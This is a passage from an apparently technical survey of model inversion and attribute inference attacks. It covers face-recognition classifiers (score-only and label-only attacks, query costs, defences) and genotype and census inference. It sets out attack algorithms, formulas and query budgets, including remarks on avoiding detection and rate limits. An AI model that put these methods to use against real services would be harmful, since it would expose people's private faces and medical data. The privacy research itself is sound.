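The large falls in attack success came with severe damage to the classifier. BREP-MI, a label-only attack, still succeeded on 20% of palmprints, the same as before quantisation. Using fewer bits did not always reduce attack success. When Liu and Zhu cut the palmprint model from 6 bits to 4, RL-MIA's success rose from 28% to 32% while the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 60%.

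Liu and Zhu then tuned the 4-bit models to restore their accuracy while limiting how far apart the classes moved. This worked well for palmprints, where accuracy was 97% and attacks succeeded 26% of the time. The tuned iris classifier recovered to 93% accuracy, but RL-MIA succeeded against it 87% of the time, almost as often as at full precision.

Quantisation gave limited protection in split inference too. Liu and Zhu reconstructed face photographs from the features of a ResNet-50 at full precision and after tuning at 3 bits. At an early layer, the lower precision reduced SSIM only from 0.96 to 0.94. At a later layer, it reduced SSIM from 0.62 to between 0.56 and 0.61, depending on the tuning. Moving the split to the later layer therefore protected the photographs much more than reducing the precision did.

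## Attacks that see only confidence scores

When a face-recognition service keeps its model on its own server, an attacker has no access to the model's gradients. They can only send pictures and compare the confidence scores the service returns.

### Searching without gradients

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that even PPA, a white-box attack, uses confidence scores to pick its starting codes and its final images. An attacker who sees only scores therefore has to replace only the gradient steps in between.

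The attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly raising one number in the latent code, querying the target with the new face, and measuring how much the victim's score changes. The attacker then repeats this for every other number. With a code of 100 numbers, each step takes 101 queries, so GMI's 1,500 steps would take about 150,000. Doing the same for the pixels of a 64 × 64 colour image would take 12,289 queries per step.

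Most attackers use a search method that only compares scores and needs no gradient. In hill climbing, the attacker makes a random change to the code and keeps it if the victim model's score rises, say from 0.02 to 0.03. Evolutionary methods work on a population of codes. MIRROR, a 2022 attack, uses a genetic algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring StyleGAN codes, then mixes and mutates them to produce the next generation.

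Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting*, tried both kinds of search. They trained a small generator on public photographs without querying the target, then searched over the generator's input codes, each only 20 numbers long. The attack used only the score of the top class, and people could identify about 60% of the reconstructed faces.

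Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, train an agent to propose good codes. In their attack, RLB-MI, the agent receives a random code s and proposes another code a, and the attacker moves to

s′ = αs + (1 − α)a

The agent's reward rises with the victim's score for the faces generated from s′ and a. It also rises with the victim's lead over the next most likely person, which discourages faces that resemble several people at once. A larger α produces more varied faces but lowers attack accuracy.

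In the main experiments, α was 0 and the agent made one proposal per round for 40,000 rounds. Scoring both faces each round takes 80,000 queries per victim. But when α is 0, s′ and a are the same code, so an attacker could skip one of the two queries and use only 40,000. On a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, RLB-MI reached 80% attack accuracy, compared with 57% for MIRROR using the same generator.

### Training a network to invert the scores

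Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, train an inverse network g instead of searching. The network is like those used against split inference, but they train it on the target's final scores for auxiliary photographs. Wen and colleagues call this attack Inv-Alignment in their benchmark.

The private data is usually an input that the model has processed. The attacker needs the victim's scores, perhaps because the victim posted them online, and a service may have released only the highest few. Yang and colleagues therefore cut the auxiliary scores in the same way before training:

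minimise over g: Σⱼ ‖g(trunc_m(f(xⱼ))) − xⱼ‖²

where trunc_m keeps the m largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With m = 2, the scores (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) become (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0).

One experiment attacked a classifier of 530 people from FaceScrub, with CelebA as auxiliary data. The reconstructed faces stayed recognisable with only the 10 highest of the 530 scores, but lost individual detail. For a photograph of a person turned sideways, the attack produced a frontal face from the top 10 or 50 scores and a side view from the top 100. The lower scores evidently carry information about the particular photograph, while the top few mostly identify the person.

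Reconstruction quality depended heavily on the auxiliary data. A network trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles reconstructed faces poorly. In another test, the attacker had the target's training photographs, and adding CelebA to them cut the average reconstruction error from 0.107 to 0.008.

This attack needs one query per auxiliary photograph and no further queries for later victims. Dionysiou and colleagues put the total at 244,306 queries, compared with 10,000 for their own attack. The 244,306 is the sum of Yang and colleagues' 195,727 CelebA photographs and 48,579 FaceScrub photographs. The attacker doesn't need to query the FaceScrub photographs, which belong to the target's owner, so 195,727 is probably the fairer number.

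Inverse networks score poorly on attack accuracy. Yang and colleagues' method scored 4% in Han and colleagues' test on ResNet-152. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) attributes such results to the training loss, which rewards getting most pixels right and gives little weight to the small details that classifiers use. The same images can still look like the victim to a person. Inverse networks also reconstruct a particular input, whereas a search usually produces a class representative.

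### Cutting the number of queries

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, reduce the number of queries by doing most of the search on a surrogate model. Their attack, SMILE, first sends the target 2,500 random faces from a StyleGAN and records the scores. Training a surrogate on these scores is difficult because a few people dominate them. When the researchers sent 20,000 faces to a classifier of 8,631 people, 66% of those people were never the top match, and doubling the number of faces barely reduced that share.

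SMILE adapts the surrogate's training to this imbalance:

1. The attacker downloads a face recogniser trained on other photographs and retrains only its last two layers, because 2,500 examples are too few to retrain the whole network.
2. Three copies of these layers learn to reproduce the target's scores. An extra loss term pushes their predictions apart, so that they pick up different information.
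3. Each face gets a weight that depends on its top match. If that person appears among the ten highest scores for c of the 2,500 faces, the weight is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9^(c+1)). This is 0.53 when c is 1 and 0.10 when c is 50, so a face matched to a rarely predicted person counts about five times as much.

These changes raised the surrogate's accuracy on the people in the private training data from 5% to 22% when the target was an Inception network trained on the VGGFace2 collection. The surrogate is still a poor classifier, but the attacker needs it only to find a starting point. They run a white-box attack on the surrogate, then refine the resulting code against the real target. A gradient-free method makes random changes to the code and keeps those that raise the target's score, using about 1,000 queries per victim.

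| Attack | Queries made once | Queries per victim | Total for 1 victim | Total for 50 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 1,100,000 |
| RLB-MI | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 4,000,000 |
| SMILE | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 52,500 |

Li and colleagues say that SMILE needs about 5% as many queries as earlier attacks. For one victim, it needs 4.4% as many as RLB-MI and 2.9% as many as MIRROR. For 50 victims, the figures are 1.3% and 4.8%. The claim holds, although excluding RLB-MI's duplicate queries would raise the 4.4% to 8.8%.

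The next table gives attack accuracy with a generator trained on FFHQ. Every result in the SMILE column uses an Inception surrogate. PPA is a white-box attack, included for comparison.

| Target model and private data | MIRROR | RLB-MI | SMILE | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VGGFace | 59% | 67% | 81% | 100% |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation, VGGFace | 61% | 61% | 64% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, VGGFace2 | 45% | 63% | 69% | 98% |
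| Inception, VGGFace2 | 55% | 71% | 90% | 100% |
| Inception, CASIA | 47% | 53% | 59% | 86% |
| SphereFace, CASIA | 22% | 16% | 48% | 59% |

SMILE's lead is less consistent when the generator is trained on CelebA. On the second model, for example, SMILE scored 63% and RLB-MI scored 71%. Judging from the percentages, each test seems to have covered only 49 people, so gaps of a few points mean little. RLB-MI's scores may also be too high, because the evaluation classifier accepted some of its badly distorted faces.

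SMILE needs fewer queries partly because it relies on auxiliary data. The downloaded recogniser can already tell faces apart, so the attacker needs queries only to learn about the people in the target model. MIRROR and RLB-MI do not use such a recogniser.

### Scores alone with mismatched photographs

RLB-MI does much worse when the public photographs come from another collection. In Han and colleagues' tests on another CelebA classifier, switching the generator's training data from CelebA to FFHQ cut RLB-MI's attack accuracy from 79% to 43% and MIRROR's from 53% to 27%.

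*Breaking the Black-Box* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2024) presents CG-MI, an attack for when only confidence scores are visible. It combines a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ with a search method called CMA-ES. The attacker draws a batch of codes from a bell-shaped distribution, scores the faces that StyleGAN2 generates from them, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best codes. The attacker also stretches the distribution in the directions that improved the score, so the next batch spreads further in those directions.

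StyleGAN2 first converts a code of 512 numbers into a set of style vectors, then generates the face from them. PPA adjusts the style vectors, but when Liu and colleagues tried this without gradients, attack accuracy was 0.03%. The search drifted to style vectors that the generator would not normally produce. CG-MI searches over the original 512 numbers instead, so every candidate passes through the conversion step and looks like a face.

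All the attacks in this comparison used FFHQ as public data and a ResNet-18 as the target.

| Attack | Access | CelebA | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLB-MI | Scores | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| BREP-MI | Labels only | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| CG-MI | Scores | 77.9% | 90.9% |
| PPA | White-box | 88.3% | 98.3% |

Liu and colleagues report that CG-MI beat the best earlier black-box attack by "more than 49%" on CelebA and 58% on FaceScrub. These are percentage points, and slightly overstated, since CG-MI's accuracy was 48.6 and 57.6 points higher than RLB-MI's. It was about 2.7 times as high on both datasets. BREP-MI did better than RLB-MI with less information, and CG-MI beat BREP-MI by about 39 points on each dataset.

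Most of CG-MI's gain over RLB-MI came from the generator. When Liu and colleagues replaced StyleGAN2 with a DCGAN, an older design like the one they used for RLB-MI, CG-MI's accuracy on CelebA fell from 78% to 33%, only about 4 points above RLB-MI. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether CMA-ES searches better than reinforcement learning.

A generator trained on the artworks in MetFaces lowered accuracy to 24% on CelebA and 59% on FaceScrub. Even the 59% probably overstates how closely the faces resemble the victims, because a separate face recogniser measured an average distance of 1.03 between these faces and the nearest real photograph of the victim, compared with 0.76 for the FFHQ generator and 1.11 for RLB-MI.

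### Whether black-box attacks rival white-box ones

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) state in *Stealthy Shield Defense* that the latest black-box attacks have outperformed the best white-box attacks, and cite RLB-MI as an example. This claim is based on Han and colleagues' own results. On CelebA, RLB-MI beat the white-box attack KEDMI on two of three target models, 80% to 77% on ResNet-152 and 79% to 74% on Face.evoLVe, but lost on VGG16, 66% to 70%.

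Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) object in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* that such comparisons involved only early attacks on low-resolution images, and they expect newer white-box attacks such as PPA to do better. PPA's results against SMILE and CG-MI support this expectation. PPA beat CG-MI by 10 points on CelebA and 7 on FaceScrub, and it beat SMILE on all six models in the table above by 10 to 34 points. With a different surrogate, SMILE nearly matched PPA on SphereFace, reaching 58.5% to PPA's 59.2%.

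The claim is doubtful even for small images. Yuan and colleagues' white-box attack, PLG-MI, reached 100% on a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, also at 64 × 64 pixels. More basically, anyone with access to the whole model can also run a query-based attack, so if a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack used that access poorly.

The gap between white-box attacks and attacks that see only confidence scores can be much larger when the target has a defence. Li and colleagues attacked a VGGFace2 classifier trained with the BiDO defence. PPA, a white-box attack, still reached 94% accuracy, while among the score-only attacks SMILE reached 22%, MIRROR 12% and RLB-MI 8%.

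### Restricting scores and queries

A service can return only the few highest scores. Yang and colleagues' attack adapts by training on shortened lists, but an attack that searches for a victim's face may never get started, because the attacker learns nothing until the victim appears on the list. If the service in SMILE's 20,000-face test had returned only the top match, random faces would have produced no score for two-thirds of the people. Dionysiou and colleagues succeeded using only the top score, so short lists are an obstacle mainly when the model is trained to recognize thousands of people.

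Rounding has a similar effect. With two decimal places, scores of 0.0003 and 0.004 both become 0.00, although the face that scored 0.004 is a far better starting point. Near the end of a search, 0.996 and 0.9999 both become 1.00, so the attacker cannot tell which face to keep. Rounding hinders the search much less between these extremes.

Zhuang and colleagues propose a defence that picks a person at random for each query, with probability proportional to the model's adjusted scores, and moves the output towards the average output for that person's photographs. It makes larger changes when the model is less certain. Different photographs of the same person then produce more similar scores, which reveal less about any one picture.

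| Target model and private data | MIRROR's accuracy | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IR-152, CelebA | 18% → 3% | 92% → 87% |
| IR-152, FaceScrub | 55% → 32% | 98% → 97% |
| VGG16, FaceScrub | 29% → 16% | 92% → 89% |

The defence lowered the service's accuracy on CelebA by five points. Because its choice is random, an attacker might recover some of the lost information by sending the same picture several times and averaging the answers.

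Charging for queries or limiting them would hinder the older attacks most. Li and colleagues put the price of a commercial face-recognition query at $0.001 or more. At that price, attacking one victim would cost at least $120 with MIRROR, $80 with RLB-MI and $3.50 with SMILE. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, RLB-MI would take 80 days per victim, while SMILE would take three and a half days for the first victim and one day for each additional victim.

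Li and colleagues also argue that a provider could easily spot these attacks because a search sends thousands of similar faces. That applies to SMILE's last 1,000 queries, but its first 2,500 are unrelated faces, and Yang and colleagues' attack sends only ordinary photographs. A provider also may not detect an attack in practice. A test of MIRROR on Microsoft's commercial Azure service used about 2,000 queries, with no sign of detection.

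Removing the scores altogether would stop all the searches described here but would not make the model safe. Zhuang and colleagues found that LOKT, an attack that uses only predicted labels, reached 50% on the undefended CelebA model where MIRROR reached 18%.

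## Attacks that see only the predicted label

When a service returns only a name, a small change to a face usually leaves that name the same, whether or not it improves the likeness. The attacker therefore learns nothing from most queries about how to change the face. The name changes only at a decision boundary, where the region of faces that the target model assigns to one person meets the region it assigns to someone else.

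The attacker also needs to start from a face that the target model labels as the victim. Labels, unlike scores, do not show which of two strangers looks more like the victim, so the attacker has to generate random faces until the model returns the victim's name. For some people this may never happen, as Li and colleagues found with their 20,000 random faces.

### Moving away from the boundary

Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, assume that a face far from every boundary is typical of its class. Their attack, BREP-MI, looks for such a face among the latent codes of a GAN trained on public photographs:

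1. Generate random faces until the target gives one of them the victim's name. Call its code z.
2. Pick 32 random directions, and in each one generate the face whose code lies at distance R from z. R starts at 2.
3. Query the target with all 32 faces. If some lose the victim's name, move z away from them. Undo the move if the new face at z loses the name too.
4. If all 32 keep the name, save z and multiply R by 1.3.
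5. Stop after 1,000 rounds in a row without a complete set of 32, and return the last saved code.

The move in step 3 is

z ← z − (α/N) Σ uₙ

where N is 32, the sum covers only the directions uₙ that lost the name, and the step size α is R/3 or 3, whichever is smaller.

In an invented example, the code has two numbers, and the target returns the victim's name whenever both are positive. The attacker starts at (1.5, 1.5) with R = 2 and tests four directions instead of 32. The target returns the name for the codes to the right, (3.5, 1.5), and above, (1.5, 3.5), but not for those to the left, (−0.5, 1.5), and below, (1.5, −0.5). The attacker therefore moves right and up. With a step size of 4, larger than the real one to keep the example short, the new code is (2.5, 2.5). The target now returns the name for all four codes at distance 2, so the attacker raises R to 2.6. At that distance, the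 codes to the left and below no longer produce the name, so the attacker again has a direction to move in.

Kahla and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, the average direction approaches the true gradient as the radius R grows. With a curved boundary, the estimate improves only up to a certain radius and then gets worse. Their experiments fit this. On one classifier, all 300 searches reached a radius of 7.43, and attack accuracy for those 300 people rose from 23% at radius 2 to 72% at radius 7.43. Accuracy was 80% among the searches that reached radius 12.55, but 70% among the one-fifth of searches that reached 16.31.

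BREP-MI's final accuracy on three CelebA classifiers was 76%, 72% and 63%. On the same models, the white-box attack GMI scored 32%, 26% and 15%, and KEDMI, a stronger white-box attack, scored 82%, 83% and 69%. BREP-MI beat GMI mostly because GMI is weak, as PLG-MI later did far better than both on the same models.

According to Kahla and colleagues, BREP-MI needs 10,000 to 16,000 queries per victim. A later count was 17.98 million queries for 300 victims, or about 60,000 each. The stopping rule probably explains the difference. About half the searches ended at a radius of 12.55, which took roughly 750 rounds to reach, and each then had to run for 1,000 more rounds without success before it stopped. At 32 or 33 queries per round, those roughly 1,750 rounds take about 57,000 queries. An attacker could avoid many of them by stopping sooner.

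### Training surrogates on labels

The later count comes from *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023). Its attack, LOKT, trains surrogate models on labels predicted by the target, then runs a white-box attack on the surrogates instead of searching the target directly.

The obvious way to train a surrogate is to query the target model with public photographs and record the labels it predicts. As with SMILE's random faces, the model hardly ever predicts the labels of some people in its private training data. Nguyen and colleagues attacked such a surrogate with KEDMI and reached 6% accuracy.

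LOKT makes its own training examples with a conditional GAN, as PLG-MI does. Early in training, a face generated for person 417 looks nothing like that person, and the target might label it 82. The attacker trains a classifier, attached to the GAN's discriminator, to label that face 82 too. The target doesn't provide gradients, but this classifier does, and the attacker uses them to push the generator towards faces that the classifier would label 417. As the generator improves, it produces faces for more of the people in the private data, so the classifier's training examples are spread more evenly across them. When KEDMI was run against this classifier, its accuracy was 42%.

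The attacker then generates 500 faces per person, has the target label all 500,000, and trains three larger surrogates on them. The attacker runs PLG-MI on the three surrogates together, using LOKT's own generator. Attack accuracy was 94%, up from 81% when PLG-MI used only the GAN's classifier.

A surrogate trained only on the target's predicted labels can still produce useful confidence scores. Nguyen and colleagues found that faces scoring above 0.9 on a surrogate usually scored highly on the target too. They attribute this to networks learning the common pattern in images of a person's face before fitting the unusual images. The surrogate therefore soon becomes confident about typical faces, and the target is confident about those as well.

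The next table gives attack accuracy against a classifier called FaceNet64, trained on three different collections. PubFig83 contains photographs of 83 public figures.

| Private photographs | Public photographs | BREP-MI | LOKT | PLG-MI (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 74% | 94% | 99% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 43% | 62% | 95% |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 40% | 59% | 93% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 37% | 54% | 89% |
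| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 56% | 80% | 100% |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 73% | 94% | 100% |

Hiding the scores therefore does not prevent inversion. With matched CelebA photographs, it reduced the attacker's success by only five points. Nguyen and colleagues also showed people five real photographs of a victim beside one reconstruction from each of the two label-only attacks, and participants preferred LOKT's 64% of the time. This supports the ranking of the two attacks but does not show how often people would recognise the victim.

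Hiding the scores mattered much more when the public photographs came from a different dataset. After a switch from CelebA to FFHQ, PLG-MI fell 4 points with white-box access, while LOKT fell 32 points and BREP-MI fell 31. LOKT runs PLG-MI on its surrogates, so most of its extra loss probably comes from the surrogates and the generator. During training with FFHQ, the target's label matched the requested person less often than with CelebA, which left the surrogates with fewer good examples. White-box attacks can also lose accuracy sharply, as KEDMI did when it fell from 81% to 54%.

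FFHQ helped with PubFig83 because the matched public set covered only 33 people, too few to train a good generator. Kahla and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own tests. When they used FFHQ instead of the matched set, BREP-MI's success rate fell from 76% to 46% on CelebA but rose from 66% to 80% on PubFig83. A large, varied collection can therefore work better than a small one from the same source.

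### When a one-off cost pays

LOKT used 12.66 million queries to attack the CelebA classifier, all of them before the final attack. BREP-MI needs almost no queries in advance but makes new ones for every victim. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between searching for the boundary in each attack and training a surrogate that many attacks can reuse.

At 60,000 queries per victim, BREP-MI needs more queries than LOKT after 211 victims. Nguyen and colleagues report that LOKT needs 30% fewer queries, which is correct for the 300 people they attacked, but the reduction would be about 79% for all 1,000 people in the classifier. If BREP-MI needs only 10,000 to 16,000 queries per victim, however, LOKT needs fewer queries only beyond a threshold somewhere between 790 and 1,270 victims, and the classifier covers only 1,000 people.

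BREP-MI is a better choice than LOKT for an attacker who wants one particular face. At Li and colleagues' price of $0.001 per query, it would cost about $60, compared with $12,660 for LOKT. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, BREP-MI would take two months and LOKT nearly 35 years.

### Sorting public photographs by label

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use far fewer queries in *Unstoppable Attack*. They send each public photograph to the target once and train a diffusion model on the photographs and the target's labels. If the target labels 400 strangers as person 417, the diffusion model learns what those 400 faces have in common.

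To attack person 417, the attacker runs the diffusion model from random noise. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the label and once without, and the attacker combines the estimates as

(1 + ω) · ε(with label) − ω · ε(without label)

where ω sets how strongly the label steers the image. Raising ω from 1 to 4 increased attack accuracy from 34% to 55%, but raising it further to 8 added only three points and made the faces less like the real photographs by LPIPS distance. The attacker then makes a final selection like PPA's, keeping the faces that retain the victim's name most often under random crops and flips.

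The attack reached 56% accuracy using 195,721 CelebA photographs against a classifier of 530 people from FaceScrub. Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time, so the target's labels supplied information about identity. Labelling the photographs took about one sixty-fifth as many queries as LOKT, although the final selection adds some for each victim. A better target made the attack stronger, raising accuracy to 67% against a VGG16 and 75% against a ResNet-152.

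In that test, Liu and colleagues had removed all 296 people who appeared in both collections. With them left in, accuracy was slightly lower, at 54%. Each of these people had about 23 photographs in CelebA, while the target assigned an average of about 370 photographs to each name. Even if it assigned all 23 to the right name, most of the photographs under that name would have been of other people.

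Liu and colleagues also report that their attack does about as well as PLG-MI, which scored 56% in the same test. But they trained PLG-MI on all the public photographs instead of the best matches for each person, and left out its final search. The comparison supports their claim that diffusion models make good generators for label-only attacks, but it does not show that an attacker who sees only labels can match one with full access.

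### Estimating the hidden scores

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, try to recover the missing scores. If an image lies far from the boundary, it takes a lot of noise to change its label, and the target is probably confident about it. The attacker collects images of the victim's class, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each one, and measures the share μ that the target now labels wrongly. The estimated distance to the boundary is

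d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is exact for a flat boundary and approximate otherwise. The attacker then trains a simple linear classifier to separate the victim's images from other people's. If w is the vector of its weights, the estimated score is

h = 1 / (1 + exp(−d‖w‖))

With invented values of σ = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 2.4, the distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 and the score is about 0.82. In a classifier with ten classes, the attacker divides the remaining 0.18 equally among the other nine classes, giving each 0.02. The attacker then repeats this for different subsets of the images and trains an inverse network on the resulting scores.

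On FaceScrub, an attacker who estimated the top score had a mean squared error of 0.221, close to the 0.219 for an attacker who saw the real top score. An attacker who saw all the scores had an error of 0.179, and one who assumed a score of 1 had 0.297. The estimate therefore seems to be a good substitute for the real top score.

Much of the face may still come from the attacker's pictures. The attacker starts with about 20 photographs of each victim, mostly taken from the side, and trains the inverse network to reproduce photographs picked at random from that set, so its output tends towards their average. Ye and colleagues do not compare the results with such an average, which would be the natural imputation baseline. When they gave the attacker CelebA photographs of other people instead, the reconstructions looked like the same average face for every victim.

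BREP-MI, LOKT and the diffusion attack need a large set of other people's faces, but no pictures of the victim. They use these public photographs to model the appearance of a human face, and the predicted labels to select faces or features. None of these experiments tests an attacker who has labels but no related images.

### Other data, defences and larger images

Attackers can apply BREP-MI to other biometrics. Liu and Zhu used it on an iris classifier that they had quantised to an average of 4.5 bits, and both the target and a separate evaluation classifier recognised the intended person 63% of the time. Adding Zhuang and colleagues' defence, which randomly alters the scores, cut this to 37%, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 88%. Altering the scores can affect a label-only attack only if it changes the top label.

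Defences that work during training gave mixed results. BiDO reduced LOKT's accuracy on CelebA to 61% and BREP-MI's to 37%. Trap-MID's hidden triggers reduced BREP-MI's accuracy to 0%, and Liu and Chen found that they also made it hard to obtain the attack's starting faces. Against an undefended model, 553 rounds of sampling found a starting face for each of 1,000 people, but 820,000 rounds against Trap-MID still left 58 people without one. Liu and Chen did not adapt BREP-MI to the triggers, though adapting PLG-MI had greatly weakened the same defence.

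*Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes making the prediction provably constant within a neighbourhood of each input, so that small changes never reveal a boundary. But BREP-MI keeps enlarging its sphere until the model stops giving some faces the target's name, so the neighbourhood would have to be large to stop it. Making models more robust could also increase leakage, since Smith and colleagues found a link between the two.

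Torp and colleagues point out that researchers have tested label-only attacks mainly on low-resolution images. Most of the face experiments described here used photographs 64 pixels wide. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on CelebA photographs 128 pixels wide, LOKT's accuracy was 71% and BREP-MI's was 50%, each about 21 points lower than on the 64-pixel version.

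## Medical and census records: inversion compared with guessing

The right dose of the blood thinner warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the difference, so researchers publish models that predict a patient's dose from their genes, age, weight and medical history. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, used such a model in reverse to infer patients' genes from their doses, and called the attack model inversion.

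*Robust Privacy* prefers the term "attribute inference" because the attack recovers only part of a record. The attacker already has the rest and could use it to make a good guess even without the model.

### Inferring a genotype from a dose

Fredrikson and colleagues used records that an international consortium had collected from 21 sites in nine countries. They trained a linear regression on 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for comparison. The private data was each patient's genotype. The attacker had:

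- the patient's stable dose of warfarin
- either basic facts (age, race, height and weight) or every attribute except the two genotypes
- the frequency of each attribute value in the population, which studies often publish
- the ability to query the model, and the typical size of its errors

The attacker tries each possible genotype t and gives it the score

score(t) = Σₓ π(y, f(x)) · Πᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ)

The sum covers every possible record x that has genotype t and matches what the attacker knows. The patient's real dose is y, the dose the model predicts is f(x), and π(y, f(x)) measures how well the two agree. For a linear regression, π is a bell curve centred on the prediction. The last factor is the product of the population frequencies pᵢ of the record's values. If the attacker knows everything except the genotype, only one record is left for each t, and its score is the genotype's frequency times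 π(y, f(x)).

With invented numbers, suppose a patient takes 25 mg a week and the model's typical error is 8 mg.

| VKORC1 genotype | Frequency | Predicted dose | Fit | Frequency × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 45% | 41 mg | 0.14 | 0.06 | 13% |
| A/G | 35% | 33 mg | 0.61 | 0.21 | 45% |
| A/A | 20% | 25 mg | 1.00 | 0.20 | 42% |

From the frequencies alone, the attacker would guess G/G. The dose fits A/A best, but A/A is rare enough that the attacker chooses A/G.

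In the real experiment, always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype was right for 36% of patients, and the attack was right for up to 58%. A regression trained on the private records to predict the genotype directly was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, the most common genotype accounts for about 75% of patients, and neither method was more accurate than always guessing it.

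The 36% baseline does not use what the attacker knows about the patient. VKORC1 variants are much more common in some ethnic groups than in others, so an attacker who knew a patient's race could probably have beaten 36% without the model. Fredrikson and colleagues did not report an imputation baseline of this kind, so the gain of 22 points may overstate the model's contribution. Their formula also treats attributes as independent, so it leaves out the direct link between race and genotype.

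### Privacy noise and patient safety

Fredrikson and colleagues then trained the model with differential privacy. Its parameter ε limits how much one patient's record can change the probability of any result. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5.

At ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about 5 points better than the baseline, and it did no better on patients in the training set than on others. At ε = 5 it did significantly better on training patients, and near ε = 20 the protection had almost disappeared.

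To find out how the noise would affect patients, the researchers simulated a 90-day clinical trial. One group started on the standard fixed dose of 10 mg a day, another on the dose from the ordinary model, and a third on the dose from a private model. Simulated doctors then adjusted each dose according to clotting tests. With ε at 5 or below, the private models raised the risk of death to as much as 1.26 times that with the fixed dose. They showed signs of improving on the fixed dose only at ε = 20 or above, where they gave little privacy. No setting the researchers tried both protected the genotype and kept the model medically useful.

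### Whether statistical inference is a privacy breach

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected to this way of describing the risk in a 2016 blog post (listed in OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* as a response to inference attacks on machine learning). He argued that statistical inference is just "science" and should not count as a privacy threat, according to the summary in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022). A dosing model has to capture how genes affect the dose, and anyone who knows that relationship can apply it to any patient, including one whose record the researchers never had.

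*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument about census data. Its example is Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies show that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can infer that his risk is higher. The studies did not violate his privacy, since they reached their conclusion before he was born. On this view, the test for a privacy violation is whether the inference would have been as accurate without the person's record.

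Fredrikson and colleagues compared their attack's accuracy for patients inside and outside the training set. It was more accurate for training patients, by 3 points for VKORC1 and 1.5 points for CYP2C9. They repeated the comparison with 100 other splits of the data and again found an advantage for training patients, which was statistically significant.

This reply is valid, because the model did reveal something specific to the people who contributed data. But it covers only about 3 of the 22 points. The other 19 or so come from the kind of inference McSherry defends, which a patient could not have prevented by refusing to take part.

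Jayaraman and Evans give a different reply. If the statistical relationship is already public, releasing the model adds no risk. If it isn't, the model may let a stranger infer something they couldn't have inferred before, and the person harmed has no reason to care whether their record was in the training set. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because withholding a record protects against a model that memorises records but not against one that reveals a pattern in the population.

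### Attacks that ignore population frequencies

The warfarin attack relies on how common each value is, so it rarely infers an uncommon one. Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, using a US social survey. The target model predicted how happy people were in their marriages, and the private attribute was whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. About 20% had said yes. Against a neural network trained on data from 15,235 people, the warfarin attack inferred "yes" six times and was right once.

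Mehnaz and colleagues' attack, CSMIA, drops the frequencies and uses the model's confidence scores. It assumes that a model is more likely to be right, and more confident, about a record containing the true value, because it saw that record in training. The attacker knows the correct label and everything else about the person, and queries the model once with each possible value of the private attribute:

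1. If the model predicts the correct label for only one value, the attacker chooses that value.
2. If it predicts the correct label for several values, the attacker chooses the one with the highest confidence.
3. If it is wrong every time, the attacker chooses the value with the lowest confidence, where the model was least sure of its mistake.

Suppose a model predicts whether people earn over $50,000, and the attacker wants to know whether a particular high earner is married. If the model predicts a high income for "married" and a low one for "single", the attacker infers that the person is married.

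The label-only version, LOMIA, starts with the people for whom only one value of the private attribute makes the target model predict the correct label, since finding them requires no confidence scores. The attacker assumes that those values are true and uses them to train a second model, which predicts the private attribute for everyone else from their other attributes and label. The attacker therefore needs all the other attributes and the correct labels for many people, not just for one victim.

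LOMIA's training examples contain many mistakes. For a decision tree trained on the survey, the first step produced 2,387 examples, and 65% had the right value. For the neural network, it produced 1,011, and 56% were right. With census records and marital status as the private attribute, between 75% and 78% were right.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who always answers "no" to the film question is right 80% of the time but identifies nobody. Mehnaz and colleagues therefore also report the geometric mean of the shares of true "yes" and true "no" cases found. Always answering "no" scores zero on this measure, and random guessing scores at most 50%. Both new attacks beat random guessing on every measure when used on the survey's decision tree, but they were not significantly better overall on the neural network.

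These baselines use no information about the individual. In the census records, age and occupation are fairly good predictors of marital status, so an attacker could often infer whether someone is married without any model of income.

### Comparing attacks with imputation

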